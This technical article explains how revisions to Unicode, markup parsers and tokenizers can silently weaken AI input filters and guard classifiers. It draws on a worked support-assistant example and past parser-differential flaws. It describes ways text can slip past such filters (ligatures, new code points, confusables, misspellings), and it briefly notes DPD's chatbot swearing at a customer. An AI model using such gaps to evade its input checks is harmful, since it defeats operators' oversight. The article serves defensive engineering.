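# How revisions to Unicode, HTML, Markdown and tokenizers change what AI input filters catch

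## What an AI input defense is and which outside standards it relies on

An AI input defense is any software step that inspects, cleans or blocks text before an AI model acts on it. Companies put these defenses in front of chatbots, email assistants and coding agents because these systems take in text from strangers, and some of it contains instructions meant to misuse the model, for instance by making it reveal private data. A defense may be a list of forbidden patterns, a program that strips dangerous markup out of a web page, or a guard classifier, which is a second, usually smaller model that labels text as acceptable or not before it reaches the main one. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes recent designs that combine rule-based filters, toxicity classifiers and dedicated moderation models.

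Almost all AI input defenses rely on standards, data files and libraries that other people maintain. These determine which characters exist, where an HTML tag ends, which strings count as links and how a sentence divides into the units a model reads. Together they make up the defense's upstream. An upstream change can cause silent degradation, in which the defense starts to pass what it used to stop, with no error message and no action by its operator. It can also make the defense start blocking ordinary messages.

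A defense can miss an attack, letting a harmful message through, or raise a false alarm, stopping a harmless one. A guard classifier gives each text a score, and the balance between these errors depends on how high the operator sets the threshold for blocking. *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, Meta's documentation for a widely used family of guards, reports results with the threshold set so that 1% of harmless English texts trigger a false alarm. The first version caught 21.2% of attacks, and its successors caught 97.5% (the larger model) and 88.7% (the smaller). At that setting, an assistant that receives 10,000 harmless emails a day would wrongly stop about a hundred of them. The operator chooses the threshold from scores measured with particular software. If an upgrade shifts the scores, the threshold stays the same and both error rates change.

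### Code points and normalization

Computers store text as numbers, and nearly all modern software uses the Unicode standard to do this. Unicode assigns characters to numbers called code points, which the Unicode Consortium's *Glossary of Unicode Terms* defines as the integers from 0 to 10FFFF in hexadecimal, about 1.1 million values. Most have no character yet. Version 18.0, released on 16 September 2026, brought the number of encoded characters to 172,808. An encoding turns code points into bytes for storage and transmission. UTF-8, for example, uses one to four bytes for each code point.

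The same text can be written as different sequences of code points. The letter ä can be a single code point, or a plain a followed by a combining mark that adds the dots. The two look the same to a reader, but a program that compares code points treats them as different strings. Normalization rewrites text so that equivalent sequences become identical. Two of the standard forms, NFD and NFC, handle only strict equivalence of this kind. NFD splits characters into their parts, and NFC splits them and then recombines them. NFKC also replaces characters that are only roughly equivalent. For example, it turns the ligature "fi", a single code point that typesetting software often leaves in PDF files, into the two letters f and i, while NFC keeps the ligature.

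That extra reach can change a text's meaning. NFKC turns a superscript 2 into an ordinary 2, so "5²" becomes "52". The Unicode Consortium advises programmers that NFKC loses information and is best suited to restricted domains such as identifiers. NFKC also doesn't merge confusables, which are different characters that look alike, such as the Latin a and the Cyrillic а. A defense needs a separate table to catch those.

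### One email through a support assistant

An online shop might use an AI support assistant to read customers' emails, open the web pages they link to and draft replies. A customer in the Maldives emails to ask for a refund, pastes in a line from a PDF invoice marked "confidential", and adds a link to the courier's tracking page. The shop holds any message containing the word "confidential" for human review.

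The email arrives as bytes, and a decoding library turns them into code points using the encoding named in the email's header. Web pages go through the same step under a different specification, the Encoding Standard that browser makers maintain. This step rarely causes trouble unless the input is malformed, in which case one library may replace a broken sequence while another skips it or reads it as several characters.

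Next the assistant normalizes the text, usually with tables that come with its programming language or with ICU, the Unicode Consortium's software library. These tables have versions, and they lag behind the standard. ICU adopted Unicode 18.0 on 27 October 2026 (Unicode Consortium, *ICU 79 Released*, 2026), nearly six weeks after the standard came out. Two machines in the same company can easily run different tables during such a gap, which is an example of version skew.

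The email and the tracking page both contain markup, so a parser has to work out their structure. A parser is a program that turns a string of characters into a tree, identifying parts such as paragraphs, links and comments that no reader will see. The HTML Standard defines how to parse web pages. Markdown, the lighter notation that chat systems favor, has a specification named CommonMark and several dialects. A sanitizer then removes unsafe parts of the tree, such as scripts, and keeps the rest. Validation, by contrast, accepts or rejects input without changing it. The lecture notes *secure input handling* say that people constantly confuse the two, and that most security problems come from parsing that is insecure, incorrect or unintended.

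Parsing can also produce characters that an earlier normalization step missed. HTML lets an author write a character as a code, such as "&amp;amp;" for an ampersand, and the character itself appears only after the parser runs. Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, advises against any conversion after a string has passed validation. His advice in *Unicode* (Ullrich, 2025) concerns web applications, but the order of steps matters just as much for AI input defenses.

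A parser differential occurs when two programs read the same input as having different structure or content. In *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, Ali and Smith start with a simple formal definition, in which two parsers accept the same input but build different trees from it. They then widen the definition because, in practice, parsers often disagree about input that neither should have accepted. The causes they identify include faulty decoding of UTF-8 and differences in how programs convert text to a standard form. Each program may look free of bugs when tested alone. The danger for the shop is that the sanitizer works from one tree and the customer's or employee's browser works from another.

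After the earlier steps, the filter applies its rules. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that companies place between their applications and AI models, has a built-in filter that looks for regular-expression patterns and keywords, then blocks the request or masks the matching text. The operator writes these rules, but what they match also depends on other parts of the system. The Unicode tables in the regular-expression engine often determine which characters match a pattern such as "any letter" or "any digit", and a keyword matches only if the earlier steps produced the expected spelling.

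The text then goes to a tokenizer, which splits it into the numbered units that a language model reads. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and maintains transformers, the library much of the field uses to run them, describes the main methods in *Tokenization in Transformers v5*. One method, Unigram, picks the most probable way to divide a string, given a large fixed vocabulary. Before it does so, the tokenizer may normalize the text a second time with its own table. In OpenVINO's tokenizer package, that table comes precompiled. The build tools can regenerate it with ICU, but this option is off by default, so an operator who upgrades ICU may leave older normalization data in the tokenizer.

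The guard classifier takes these tokens and returns a label. Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, the first version of the guard above, is a DeBERTa-v2 text classifier that runs through the transformers library, and its listing shows about 4.5 million downloads. Other guards return more detailed results. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a model that assigns a category of harm and a jailbreak strategy (a jailbreak is a prompt that talks a model out of its restrictions), and also detects refusals in the main model's replies. *Sentra-Guard* (2025) describes a guard in which a translation engine turns every foreign-language prompt into English before the tokenizer from another model, DistilBERT, splits the result, so a new version of the translation engine is another upstream change that can affect this guard.

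If the email passes, the main model's own tokenizer splits it into tokens again for the main model. The model writes an answer in Markdown, which a renderer converts to HTML and a browser displays. These last two programs determine which strings become links, so they affect whether the checks covered the right text, even though they run after every check has finished.

### Three ways a defense weakens

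A defense can start missing text it used to catch because one of its own libraries changes. In the invoice line, for example, the PDF has left an "fi" ligature in "confidential". As long as the assistant applies NFKC, the ligature becomes f and i, and the shop's rule matches. If an upgrade replaces NFKC with NFC or drops normalization, the unchanged rule no longer matches, even though the word looks the same on screen.

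Something similar happened in version 5 of the transformers library, released in January 2026, which left some tokenizers without their precompiled normalization table. In February the maintainer Arthur Zucker listed the omission among "a few issues we did not catch" (ArthurZucker (2026), in *Auto detect wrong mapping models*) and restored the table, describing it as very important for models like T5, an older Google language model. The DeBERTa-v2 tokenizer in Hugging Face's code accepts a similar table, so guards like Prompt Guard could conceivably be affected, but nobody has published a test that shows such an effect.

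There is firmer evidence that a library upgrade can change a classifier's scores. In *Inconsistent GPT2Model results between transformers versions*, a user describes a text classifier that gave different scores for the same input after an upgrade, although the model was the same. The scores differed even though the user had manually set an option whose default had changed in an earlier release. The user had to upgrade because the old version had security flaws. The classifier was not an AI guard, but a guard built the same way would have the same problem. Releases that could cause such changes are also more frequent now. Hugging Face's *transformers 5.0.0* announced that minor releases would come every week instead of every five weeks.

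A defense can also stay the same while the model or renderer behind it changes. As a harmless example, suppose the shop rejects emails longer than 8,000 tokens, as counted by the main model's tokenizer. If the vendor then replaces the model with one whose tokenizer splits the same text into more tokens, the shop will start rejecting some long but innocent complaints. tianpan.co's *Tokenizer Churn* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, describes this kind of failure after an upgrade the vendor had presented as a drop-in replacement. A renderer update might also start making bare web addresses clickable, even though the shop's link rule doesn't count them as links.

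Some guards depend even more closely on the main model because they classify its embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent text. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a simple toxicity classifier on embeddings from small Qwen models, froze it, and then altered the embeddings to imitate a model update. The classifier's ROC-AUC, the chance that it scores a random toxic comment above a random acceptable one, fell from 85–90% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so an operator who watched confidence alone could easily have missed the drop in accuracy.

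The experiment is poor evidence that a typical model update breaks such a guard, though it makes a good case for retesting the guard after every update. The researchers added artificial noise instead of comparing real versions of a model, as they acknowledge. The noise also seems larger than the abstract suggests. In the abstract, a magnitude of 0.02 corresponds to a turn of about one degree, but the paper's formula for Gaussian drift adds noise of that size to every coordinate. Over 896 coordinates, this comes to 0.02 × √896, or about 0.6 of the embedding's length, which is a turn of roughly 30 degrees.

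Finally, a standard can add characters or syntax that the defense has no entry for. Unicode 18.0 added signs for the Maldivian rufiyaa, the UAE dirham and the Omani rial. Suppose the shop masks amounts of money before they reach the model, using a pattern for "currency symbol followed by digits". If its tables come from an earlier version of Unicode, the rufiyaa sign is an unassigned code point, and the customer's refund amount goes through unmasked. An operator who freezes every library to avoid losing the ligature will still have this problem, because it comes from a table that wasn't updated.

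### The search for a confirmed incident

A search of public incident records, support forums and bug trackers up to early December 2026 found no case in which a deployed AI filter was demonstrably weakened by a revision of a standard rather than by a new attack or an ordinary bug.

The closest reports concern Microsoft's hosted content filter. In August 2025 the developer Jack Donoher wrote in *Updates to content filtering?* (2025) that a prompt for turning incident reports into structured data had triggered the self-harm filter about 60% of the time, then stopped triggering it even though the prompt, model and settings had not changed. A volunteer moderator replied that the filter has no public changelog and that Microsoft can tune the classifiers without changing the API version. In January 2026 a developer at LG Electronics reported in *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* (2026) that harmless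 Korean questions about the news, once blocked as highly violent, now passed with a low-severity warning. Support staff supplied filter settings that blocked sensitive prompts and closed the case without publishing a cause. The filter may have improved in both cases, but the operators had no way to tell, and nothing connects either change to a standard.

Mismatched components caused a more drastic failure when a user tested Llama Guard, another Meta classifier. In *Llama Guard 1B Model Predictions After Quantization*, Baharababah found that compressed copies of the model labeled everything "unsafe" with the original tokenizer and everything "safe" with the tokenizer that came with them. The compression may have contributed, and no upstream revision was involved.

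Two other incidents are only superficially similar, since neither account mentions a change to a text standard. A fault in Discord's image moderation made it mistake spreadsheets and chessboards for harmful content, which led to more than 8,000 wrongful bans, according to OECD's *Discord AI Moderation Bug Wrongfully Bans Over 8,000 Users* (2026). OECD's *DPD AI Chatbot Disabled After Swearing and Criticism* (2024) reports that the delivery firm DPD switched off a support chatbot after it swore at a customer following a software update.

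The lack of a confirmed case is weak reassurance, because this kind of failure raises no error and providers seldom publish the information needed to investigate it. *Silent Updates* (2026) judges disclosure partly by whether a provider describes safety-relevant differences between model versions, such as changed refusal rates. Without that information, an operator who sees a filter's behavior shift can rarely trace the reason. Still, missing records do not prove that there were hidden incidents. The concern rests on documented changes to the standards and libraries, including the Unicode Consortium's remark in version 18.0 about attacks on AI applications, and on failures in older software, such as the Spotify account takeover. The claim that such changes weaken AI filters is, for now, an inference.

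## Past security failures caused by programs reading the same text differently

An AI filter can degrade without anyone noticing, and older software has failed in closely related ways. In each of the four cases below, a security check and the program that later acted on the text interpreted it differently. Changes in the programming language Python caused the failures at Spotify and in Python's own address-checking module. The flaws in Python's URL splitting and in the login library ruby-saml arose without an upgrade. Developers have since fixed all four.

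### Checks that an upgrade broke

The music service Spotify lets people choose usernames in almost any script. To stop two users from having names that differ only in capitalization or near-identical symbols, it converts every name to a canonical form and allows one account per form. In June 2013, Spotify described publicly how this conversion had failed some years earlier.

Several parts of Spotify's system ran the conversion on every name they received, including names that another part had already converted. This is safe only if the conversion is idempotent, meaning that a second run changes nothing. Lowercasing is idempotent, and Spotify's engineers believed that their more elaborate function was too. It came from Twisted, a Python framework for network software, and followed *Nodeprep* (Saint-Andre and Hildebrand, 2003), a draft standard for usernames in the chat protocol XMPP. *Nodeprep*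 covers only the characters in Unicode 3.2.

Under Python 2.4, Twisted's function raised an error whenever a name contained a character newer than Unicode 3.2. After Python 2.5 changed the standard library's Unicode module, the function converted these names instead of rejecting them. Some came out in capitals on the first run and in lowercase on the second. The function was probably using data from different Unicode versions. Its lowercasing table would have had no entry for the newer characters, while the updated normalization data turned them into ordinary capitals, which only a second run could lowercase.

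Spotify's password-reset process ran the conversion more than once, so a reset requested for one account could take effect on another. A user reported this on the company's support forum and, when the forum manager asked for proof, changed the manager's password within minutes. Spotify stopped all new registrations for a few hours, then reopened them only for names that the conversion left unchanged. The permanent fix runs the old conversion function twice and rejects any name for which the results differ. Replacing the function would have been difficult because Spotify had stored canonical names in several databases.

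The engineers made this repair without knowing that a Python upgrade had caused the problem. They learned this only when they contacted Twisted's developers while writing the 2013 post. Twisted had already fixed the function in version 11.0.0. A later copy of Twisted's code loads the Unicode 3.2 tables by name, so newer tables in Python no longer affect it.

Python's developers, by contrast, deliberately removed a check from the ipaddress module. The module converts network addresses such as 192.168.0.10 into a form that programs can compare with lists of permitted or forbidden machines. Some software reads a number with a leading zero as octal (base 8), so 010 means eight instead of ten. Until version 3.7, the module rejected any address in which a leading zero made the value ambiguous.

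In March 2019, Croteau (2019) argued on Python's bug tracker that the check for leading zeros in IPv4 addresses was unnecessary. He said he had never seen anyone use octal addresses, and that the module was rejecting many valid decimal ones. He gave interoperability as the reason for his patch, *Remove check for leading zeroes in IPv4 addresses*, because many other tools write decimal addresses with leading zeros. The maintainer Nick Coghlan accepted it for Python 3.8 on 30 March. Less than 90 minutes later, another developer, Serhiy Storchaka, pointed out that Windows tools still read such numbers as octal and warned that the change could create a security hole.

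Coghlan replied that the module would strip the zeros, so a program could use it to clean an address before passing it on. This works only if the program passes on the cleaned version. If it checks an address with ipaddress and then hands the original string to a tool that reads octal, it may approve one machine and connect to another.

Python 3.8 was released in October 2019 without the check, though its documentation still described the old behavior. Two years to the day after Storchaka's warning, George-Cristian Bîrzan and Felipe Rodrigues separately reported the flaw to Python's security team. It is now listed in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2021-29921. The developers restored the check in a stricter form that rejects all leading zeros. According to Python Security's *ipaddress leading zeros in IPv4 address*, the fix was released in version 3.9.5 in May 2021 and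 in 3.8.12 at the end of August. Someone who stayed on Python 3.8 and installed every update would have had the flaw for more than 22 months.

Part of the delay came from a disagreement over whose fault it was. Steve Dower, a Python developer, considered the problem an inconsistency with other vulnerable libraries, not a flaw in Python, and wanted strict checking to be optional in existing releases. Victor Stinner objected that developers may unknowingly use ipaddress through someone else's package, and so would not know to switch the option on. Łukasz Langa, who managed the releases, considered the risk low and at first left version 3.8 unchanged, because the fix would make programs reject stored settings that contained leading zeros. He changed his mind when he learned that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had rated the flaw critical, which led security scanners to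 flag Python 3.8.

The removal and the repair both changed which addresses a program accepted, but only the repair was easy to notice, because an address with a leading zero that had passed after an update to 3.8 produced an error after an update to 3.9.5.

### Flaws that needed no upgrade

Programs often use the host name in a web address to decide which cookies or passwords to send. Python's urlsplit function finds the host name by looking for separators such as the slash. Developers who used it for this assumed that the software making the connection would find the same host.

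Browsers apply NFKC normalization to internationalized domain names, which can contain letters outside the English alphabet, before connecting. NFKC replaces a few single characters with text that includes a separator, which can change where the host name ends. Dower (2019) explained that Python's urlsplit function did not normalize, so it could return a different host name than a browser would use, and a program might send a user's login details to the wrong server. He wrote in a security notice, *urlsplit does not handle NFKC normalization*, that all versions of Python were affected, so an upgrade could not have caused the flaw.

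Since the March 2019 repair, listed as CVE-2019-9636, urlsplit raises an error if NFKC would introduce any of five separators into the part of the address that holds the host name. A developer who needs to accept such an address can normalize it before splitting it. Dower chose not to cover characters that NFKC turns into a full stop, because they do not change where urlsplit finds the host. The repair also unintentionally skipped anything before an @ sign, where an address can carry a username and password. Python Security's *urlsplit does not handle NFKC normalization (second fix)* credits Riccardo Schirone of the software company Red Hat with reporting this gap, which the developers closed in June 2019.

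The flaws in ruby-saml affected logins. Many organizations have a central service that confirms who an employee is and tells other applications. Under the SAML standard, this service sends each application a signed XML message naming the user. Ruby applications can use the ruby-saml library to verify the message. The library must check that the signature protects the same statement from which the application will take the username.

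Verifying a SAML message takes two steps. The message contains a digest, a short fingerprint calculated from the statement about the user, and the signature covers the digest instead of the statement. The library therefore has to confirm that the statement matches the digest and that the signature covers that same digest.

ruby-saml did this with two XML parsers, REXML and Nokogiri, taking some elements from one and some from the other. GitHub Security Lab found that the two could return different elements for an identical query. The library might then match the statement to one digest and the signature to another. Both steps succeeded, although nothing connected them, and anyone who held a single valid signature from an organization's login service could sign in as any of its users.

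GitHub's *Sign in as anyone* describes how the company discovered this in late 2024 while deciding whether to adopt the library. A researcher in its bug bounty program and a GitHub employee both noticed the two parsers while reading the code. Each found a different way to make the parsers disagree, and the second bypassed the fix planned for the first. GitHub also found the problem in a product from its competitor GitLab and warned that company.

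Version 1.18.0 fixed both flaws, CVE-2025-25291 and CVE-2025-25292, in March 2025. It kept both parsers because removing one would have broken applications that relied on the library's existing interface. The fix for an older line of releases was incomplete. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66567* (2025), a December advisory, reports that versions up to 1.12.4 could still let an attacker bypass the login check.

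### The argument for equivalent parsers

Researchers in language-theoretic security had by then offered a general explanation for failures of this kind. They treat a program's valid inputs as a formal language, a precisely defined set of strings, and the parser as the machine that decides whether a string belongs to that set. In 2011 Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues argued in *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* that when programs exchange data, their security depends on their parsers performing equivalent computations. On this view, a check is sound only if the checker and the program that acts on the text accept the same language.

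Two programs can accept the same strings and still have a parser differential. After the 2019 change, ipaddress and the Windows tools both accepted 010, but ipaddress read it as ten and the Windows tools read it as eight. For a check to work, the checker and the consumer must derive the same structure from every string that the checker lets through. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (2011), a longer report by the same group, describes parse tree differential analysis, which tests this condition by giving two programs the same input and comparing the trees they build. When applied to the certificates that identify websites, the method uncovered many vulnerabilities, some of which would have let an attacker obtain a certificate for any site.

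The theory also implies a limit on testing whether two grammars define the same language. Linguists and computer scientists rank formal languages by the power of the machine needed to recognize them. An algorithm can compare grammars for the simplest class, which includes many fixed-length formats, and for deterministic context-free languages, which allow nesting but can be read in one pass without guessing. Beyond these the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every pair of grammars. Sassaman and colleagues conclude that programs should exchange messages in the simplest format that meets their needs, and they consider JSON, a common data format, close to their ideal for nested data.

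This result concerns all possible pairs of grammars, so it does not rule out proving that two particular parsers agree. A simple format does not guarantee agreement either. IPv4 addresses belong to the easiest class, so in theory developers could easily have compared how different programs read them. Storchaka identified the disagreement on the day of the change, but it remained because his colleagues gave more weight to compatibility.

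Sassaman and colleagues' criticism of Postel's law, the old internet maxim that programs should be "liberal in what you accept from others", better explains that choice. They argue that the maxim helps programs work together at the expense of consistent parsing. *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle* (2012), by Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus, puts some of the blame for the internet's insecurity on misinterpretations of the maxim. Croteau's patch closely followed the liberal reasoning that Python should accept addresses with leading zeros because other tools wrote them.

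### Which failures a shared parser would have prevented

A shared parser would have prevented the ipaddress failure, because the program that checked an address and the tool that connected to it would both have read 010 as the same number. But the connecting tool often belongs to the operating system or runs on another machine, so a Python developer can't replace its parser.

It would also have removed the disagreement inside ruby-saml, though a smaller change would have been enough. GitHub points out that the library had already extracted the signed part of the message to verify the signature. If the library had taken the digest from that same part, it would have been secure in this case even with two parsers.

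Fixing the urlsplit failure required changing the order of the steps, because one program split the address before normalization and the other split it afterwards. Even with a shared parser, the two programs could still have disagreed.

Every part of Spotify's system called the same conversion function, and the failure arose because that function gave a different result when run again on its own output. The system would therefore have complied with a rule requiring the checker and the consumer to use the same parser.

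A different rule covers all four cases. The program that acts should use the result that the check approved instead of deriving its own from the original text. Under this rule, Spotify would have converted each name once and kept the result. A program using ipaddress would have connected to the cleaned address, and one using urlsplit would have normalized the URL, split it and connected to the host it had checked. ruby-saml would have used the digest it had verified. Following this rule is often easier than proving that two parsers agree, because developers don't need to know how the second parser works. They do need to control what the second program receives.

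### How far the lessons apply to AI filters

Intrusion detection systems, which watch network traffic for attacks on the computers behind them, do a similar job to AI filters and are older. Thomas Ptacek and Timothy Newsham showed in 1998 that such a monitor could reassemble traffic into different contents from those the protected computer received. Sassaman and colleagues concluded more generally that a monitor helps only to the extent that it processes input the same way as its target. They added that a more elaborate monitor may be less reliable, because it is harder to establish that the two match. Applying this conclusion to AI filters is an inference, but a strong one for every step before the model.

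Those steps have exact outputs, which an operator can compare. In the online shop's assistant, the keyword rule and the main model should receive the same normalized text, and the model should get the sanitized page instead of the original. HTML sanitizers have had similar flaws. Spotify's test, which runs a cleaning step twice and checks whether the second run changes anything, is useful here too. Decoding HTML character codes fails this test because, if an email explains how to write such a code, the second run can turn the code into the character itself. An assistant that decodes in two places may therefore check one text and pass on a different one.

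The comparison becomes weaker once the text reaches the model. A language model has no grammar that separates valid input from invalid. Both it and a guard classifier process any sequence of tokens, so they accept the same language in the formal sense even when the guard is useless. An operator can make sure that both receive the same characters and, if they share a tokenizer, the same tokens, but there are no parse trees to compare after that. A model will usually understand "confidental", with a letter missing, or the French "confidentiel", while the shop's rule for "confidential" matches neither. This mismatch is not a parsing error, and revising a standard would not fix it.

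It is also harder to tell when an AI filter has broken. One bad username proved that Spotify's function had failed, but a guard classifier misses some attacks even when nothing has changed. A single missed message therefore doesn't show that an upgrade did damage. The operator has to compare error rates before and after the upgrade, on enough examples to distinguish a real change from chance.

The older fixes would also block more legitimate input in an AI system. Spotify and Python both chose to refuse doubtful input, which is reasonable for a username or a network address because the sender can easily supply another. A support assistant that refused every email NFKC would change would reject a customer whose invoice contains an "fi" ligature. For free text, the operator usually has to convert the input to one form and pass that on, even though the conversion loses some information.

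## Finding which versions a deployed defense uses

Operators need to know which programs handle a text and how old each program's data is before they can ensure that a check and the program behind it use the same text. One assistant may contain half a dozen copies of the Unicode tables, several HTML and Markdown parsers, and two tokenizers, all updated on different schedules.

### Making the inventory

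The simplest way to find which versions a deployed defense uses is to follow one message from arrival to reply and list every program that handles its text. The list will include parts that a list of installed packages would miss, such as the database and the employee's browser. For each program, the operator records its version, the version of its data and how they found both. The operator should check versions inside the deployed system, because a developer's laptop may have different ones.

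Programming languages usually make it easy to find which Unicode version they use. In Python, `unicodedata.unidata_version` returns the version, and the built-in regular-expression engine uses the same data. Python also includes Unicode 3.2 data for older internet standards. The equivalents are `process.versions.unicode` in Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, and `RbConfig::CONFIG["UNICODE_VERSION"]` in Ruby. Java's standard library has no such function, but the documentation for its `Character` class gives the version.

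ICU reports its Unicode version through `u_getUnicodeVersion`. A machine may have several copies of ICU, because the operating system, browser and database can each include one. PostgreSQL can use two sets of Unicode tables, its own and ICU's. In version 17 and later, `unicode_version()` reports the version of PostgreSQL's own tables, and `icu_unicode_version()` reports the version of ICU's.

Some regular-expression engines have their own Unicode tables. PCRE2 reports its Unicode version through `pcre2_config`, while Python's third-party `regex` package gives it only in the documentation. If an engine has no version function, the operator can test it with currency signs. Unicode added the Kyrgyz som sign in version 14.0, the Saudi riyal sign in 17.0 and the Maldivian rufiyaa sign in 18.0. An engine that recognizes the som as a currency symbol but not the riyal has data from one of the versions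 14.0 through 16.0. This test covers only character classes, and the same program may normalize text with a different table.

For an HTML parser, the operator can record only the software's version, because the HTML Standard changes continuously and has no version numbers. A program may also run with a newer copy of a library than the one it was built with. According to the draft of *What's new in Python 3.16* in the Python documentation, the next release will add constants that give the build-time version of several libraries, including the XML parser Expat. It will also use the operating system's C library to decode text in encodings that Python can't decode itself, so the inventory will need to include that library too.

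A tokenizer consists of library code and data files that come with the model, and either can change without the other. The operator should record the library's version and a hash of each file, which is a short value that changes if the file does. With a hosted service, the operator can record only the model name, API version and date, and should mark the rest as undisclosed. Logging the known versions with each verdict lets the operator trace later changes.

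### How Unicode 18.0 reaches Java and Python

Unicode 18.0 came out on 16 September 2026. OpenJDK's *JDK 27 Early-Access Release Notes* (2026) date Java 27's release to 15 September, one day too early to include it. Python 3.15 came out on 9 October, but the Python documentation's *What's new in Python 3.15* (2026) still lists Unicode 17.0. The Unicode Consortium released its updated locale data on 22 October and ICU 79, which supports Unicode 18.0, on 27 October.

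OpenJDK, the project that develops Java, cannot adopt a new Unicode version until ICU supports it, because Java takes its normalization data from ICU4J, the Java edition of ICU. Unicode 17.0 came out on 9 September 2025, but OpenJDK had to wait for ICU4J 78.1. Naoto Sato added both to Java's source code on 18 November (Sato, 2025, *Update Unicode Data Files to 17.0.0*). They reached users in Java 26 on 17 March 2026, more than six months after the standard came out (Oracle, 2026, *Consolidated JDK 26 Release Notes*). If OpenJDK keeps to this pattern, Unicode 18.0 will probably arrive in Java 28, due in March 2027 (InfoQ, 2026).

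Python's developers generate their tables directly from the Unicode Consortium's files instead of waiting for ICU. CPython, the standard version of Python, had Unicode 17.0 in its source code two days after publication, but users waited 13 months for a release that included it. Python 3.14 was almost finished when Unicode 17.0 was published and came out in October 2025 with Unicode 16.0, so the new tables first appeared in Python 3.15. Python's developers stop adding features in May, four months before a new Unicode version usually arrives.

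Python 3.16 should include Unicode 18.0. Its release is planned for 5 October 2027, according to the project's planning documents, the Python Enhancement Proposals. Unicode 19.0 will probably be out by then. If Python and Unicode both keep to their autumn schedules, the newest stable Python will always be one Unicode version behind.

The parts of one system can use different Unicode versions for much longer, because many companies stay on an old release for years. Python 3.15 will receive security updates until about October 2031. Java 25 uses Unicode 16.0, and Azul, which distributes Java, will support that Java release until September 2033. An operator could therefore run Java 25 alongside ICU 79 for almost seven years without using unsupported software. Unicode 17.0 added 4,803 characters and 18.0 added 13,007, so ICU 79 would recognize 17,810 characters whose code points Java 25 treats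 as unassigned.

A filter's operator has to be more careful about Unicode updates than the developers of most Java programs, because an old character class doesn't match newly assigned characters. The shop's money-masking rule missed the rufiyaa sign for this reason. OpenJDK's *Update Unicode Data Files to 16.0.0* rates the compatibility risk as minimal because the changes "are simply new assignments of code points, new scripts, and new blocks." That rating is reasonable for most Java programs.

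### Mixed versions in published software

Even a single function can combine two Unicode versions. The Ruby package *Unicode::Confusable*, documented on RubyDoc.info, tests whether two strings look alike. It converts each to NFD, removes ignorable characters, replaces confusables using a table, normalizes again and compares the results. The table comes from Unicode 17.0, but the normalization depends on the installed version of Ruby. An older Ruby might leave a recently added character whole where newer data would split it, and the table's entries for its parts would then not apply. This effect is an inference, since the documentation mentions the dependency but reports no wrong result.

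The same package also lacks a check for lookalikes involving right-to-left text, although the Unicode security standard it follows now includes one. The package's version number therefore indicates the age of its data but not how much of the standard it implements.

ICU4X, the Unicode Consortium's newer library for browsers, phones and other devices, had a similar split in version 2.3, released in August 2026. Its character, word and sentence segmenters, which find the boundaries between those units, used Unicode 17 rules by default. The segmenter that finds possible line breaks used them only if developers called a new function, `new_17`. A preview of a redesigned engine was available for all four segmenters through `new_neo`. Two programs with the same ICU4X release could therefore divide text differently. Line breaks seldom matter to a filter, but a rule that matches whole words would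 depend on the word segmenter, so the inventory should include which function the program calls.

Developers sometimes leave character rules to another project on purpose. *Post-normalization performed on the Username field* (Sim4n6, June 2023) reported that the web framework Django removed spaces from the ends of a username before applying NFKC, which could then produce new ones. Natalia Bidart, who handled the report for Django, accepted it as a bug but not as a security problem. She passed on a suggestion to add the characters involved to Django's own normalization. She also passed on the objection that Django probably shouldn't duplicate Unicode's data and should rely on Python's, which Python's developers update with each release.

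The objection makes sense because a second copy would need its own maintenance and could end up differing from the first. But without one, a site's username rules can change when its operator upgrades Python but not Django. Newer data would not have solved the reported problem, which came from the order of the steps. In July 2024 another contributor, George Kussumoto, leaned towards leaving the code unchanged, partly because Django's standard user model checks the name again after normalization.

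Mixing Unicode tables has caused at least one documented error. The changelog of a package on PyPI, Python's public package index, describes a fix for wrong digit values, which occurred because part of the code used Python's Unicode tables instead of the package's own.

Version labels can be misleading too. In December 2025, nine months before Unicode 18.0 existed, McKinstry (2025) uploaded version 18.0.0 of the package python-unicodedata2 to the Linux distribution Debian, noting that he had built it with Unicode 17 data. Comments in source code can also be out of date. Lu (2024), reviewing Java's move to Unicode 16.0 in *Update Unicode Data Files to 16.0.0*, noticed that a comment in the regular-expression code still gave the version as 15.1. The result of a query or a test is more reliable than either kind of label.

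### What a software bill of materials leaves out

Many companies already keep a software bill of materials, or SBOM, a file that lists the components of a program. According to Real Python's *software bill of materials (SBOM)*, the file typically gives each library's name, exact version and unique identifier. A scanning tool can produce it automatically. When someone discovers a flaw in a library, the company can search its SBOMs to see which programs are affected.

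These tools depend largely on the records that package managers keep, so they can miss software bundled inside another package, which security researchers call a phantom dependency. *PEP 770* (Larson, 2025) gives the example of Pillow, a Python imaging package. Its ready-to-install version contains 16 compiled libraries, and the common scanners Syft and Grype detected none of them. The proposal, which Python's developers accepted in April 2025, lets a package include its own SBOM in a standard folder. Larson's follow-up, *PEP 770 was accepted in April, what's happened since?*, reports that more than 300 projects on PyPI had done so. That is a tiny share of PyPI's projects, but it should grow because auditwheel, which many projects use to bundle compiled libraries, now supports the standard.

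A Unicode table is even easier to miss than a bundled library, because it is data with no package name or version of its own. Python's developers turn the Unicode Consortium's files into C code and compile it into the interpreter. CPython's *update Unicode to 16.0.0* added 23,668 lines and removed 21,778, but an SBOM would normally show only a new Python version. Java's source code also includes a binary copy of ICU's data. In both cases, an SBOM can meet the usual standard for completeness without mentioning Unicode.

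The operator can add the missing entries by hand. SBOM formats also allow "known unknowns", components known to be present but not fully identified, and Larson recommends using them when in doubt. They suit a hosted model or an unlabeled normalization table, since listing a component with incomplete details is more useful than omitting it.

### The support assistant's version table

The table below shows what the online shop might find in early December 2026. The configuration is invented, but the software is real.

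| Part of the assistant | Version found | How the shop found it | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email normalization and keyword rule | Python 3.15, Unicode 17.0 | `unicodedata.unidata_version` | One version behind the current standard |
| Tracking-page normalization | Java 25, Unicode 16.0 | Java documentation | **One version behind the email step** |
| Money-masking rule | `regex` package, Unicode 14.0 to 16.0 | Currency-sign test | **Misses the riyal and rufiyaa signs** |
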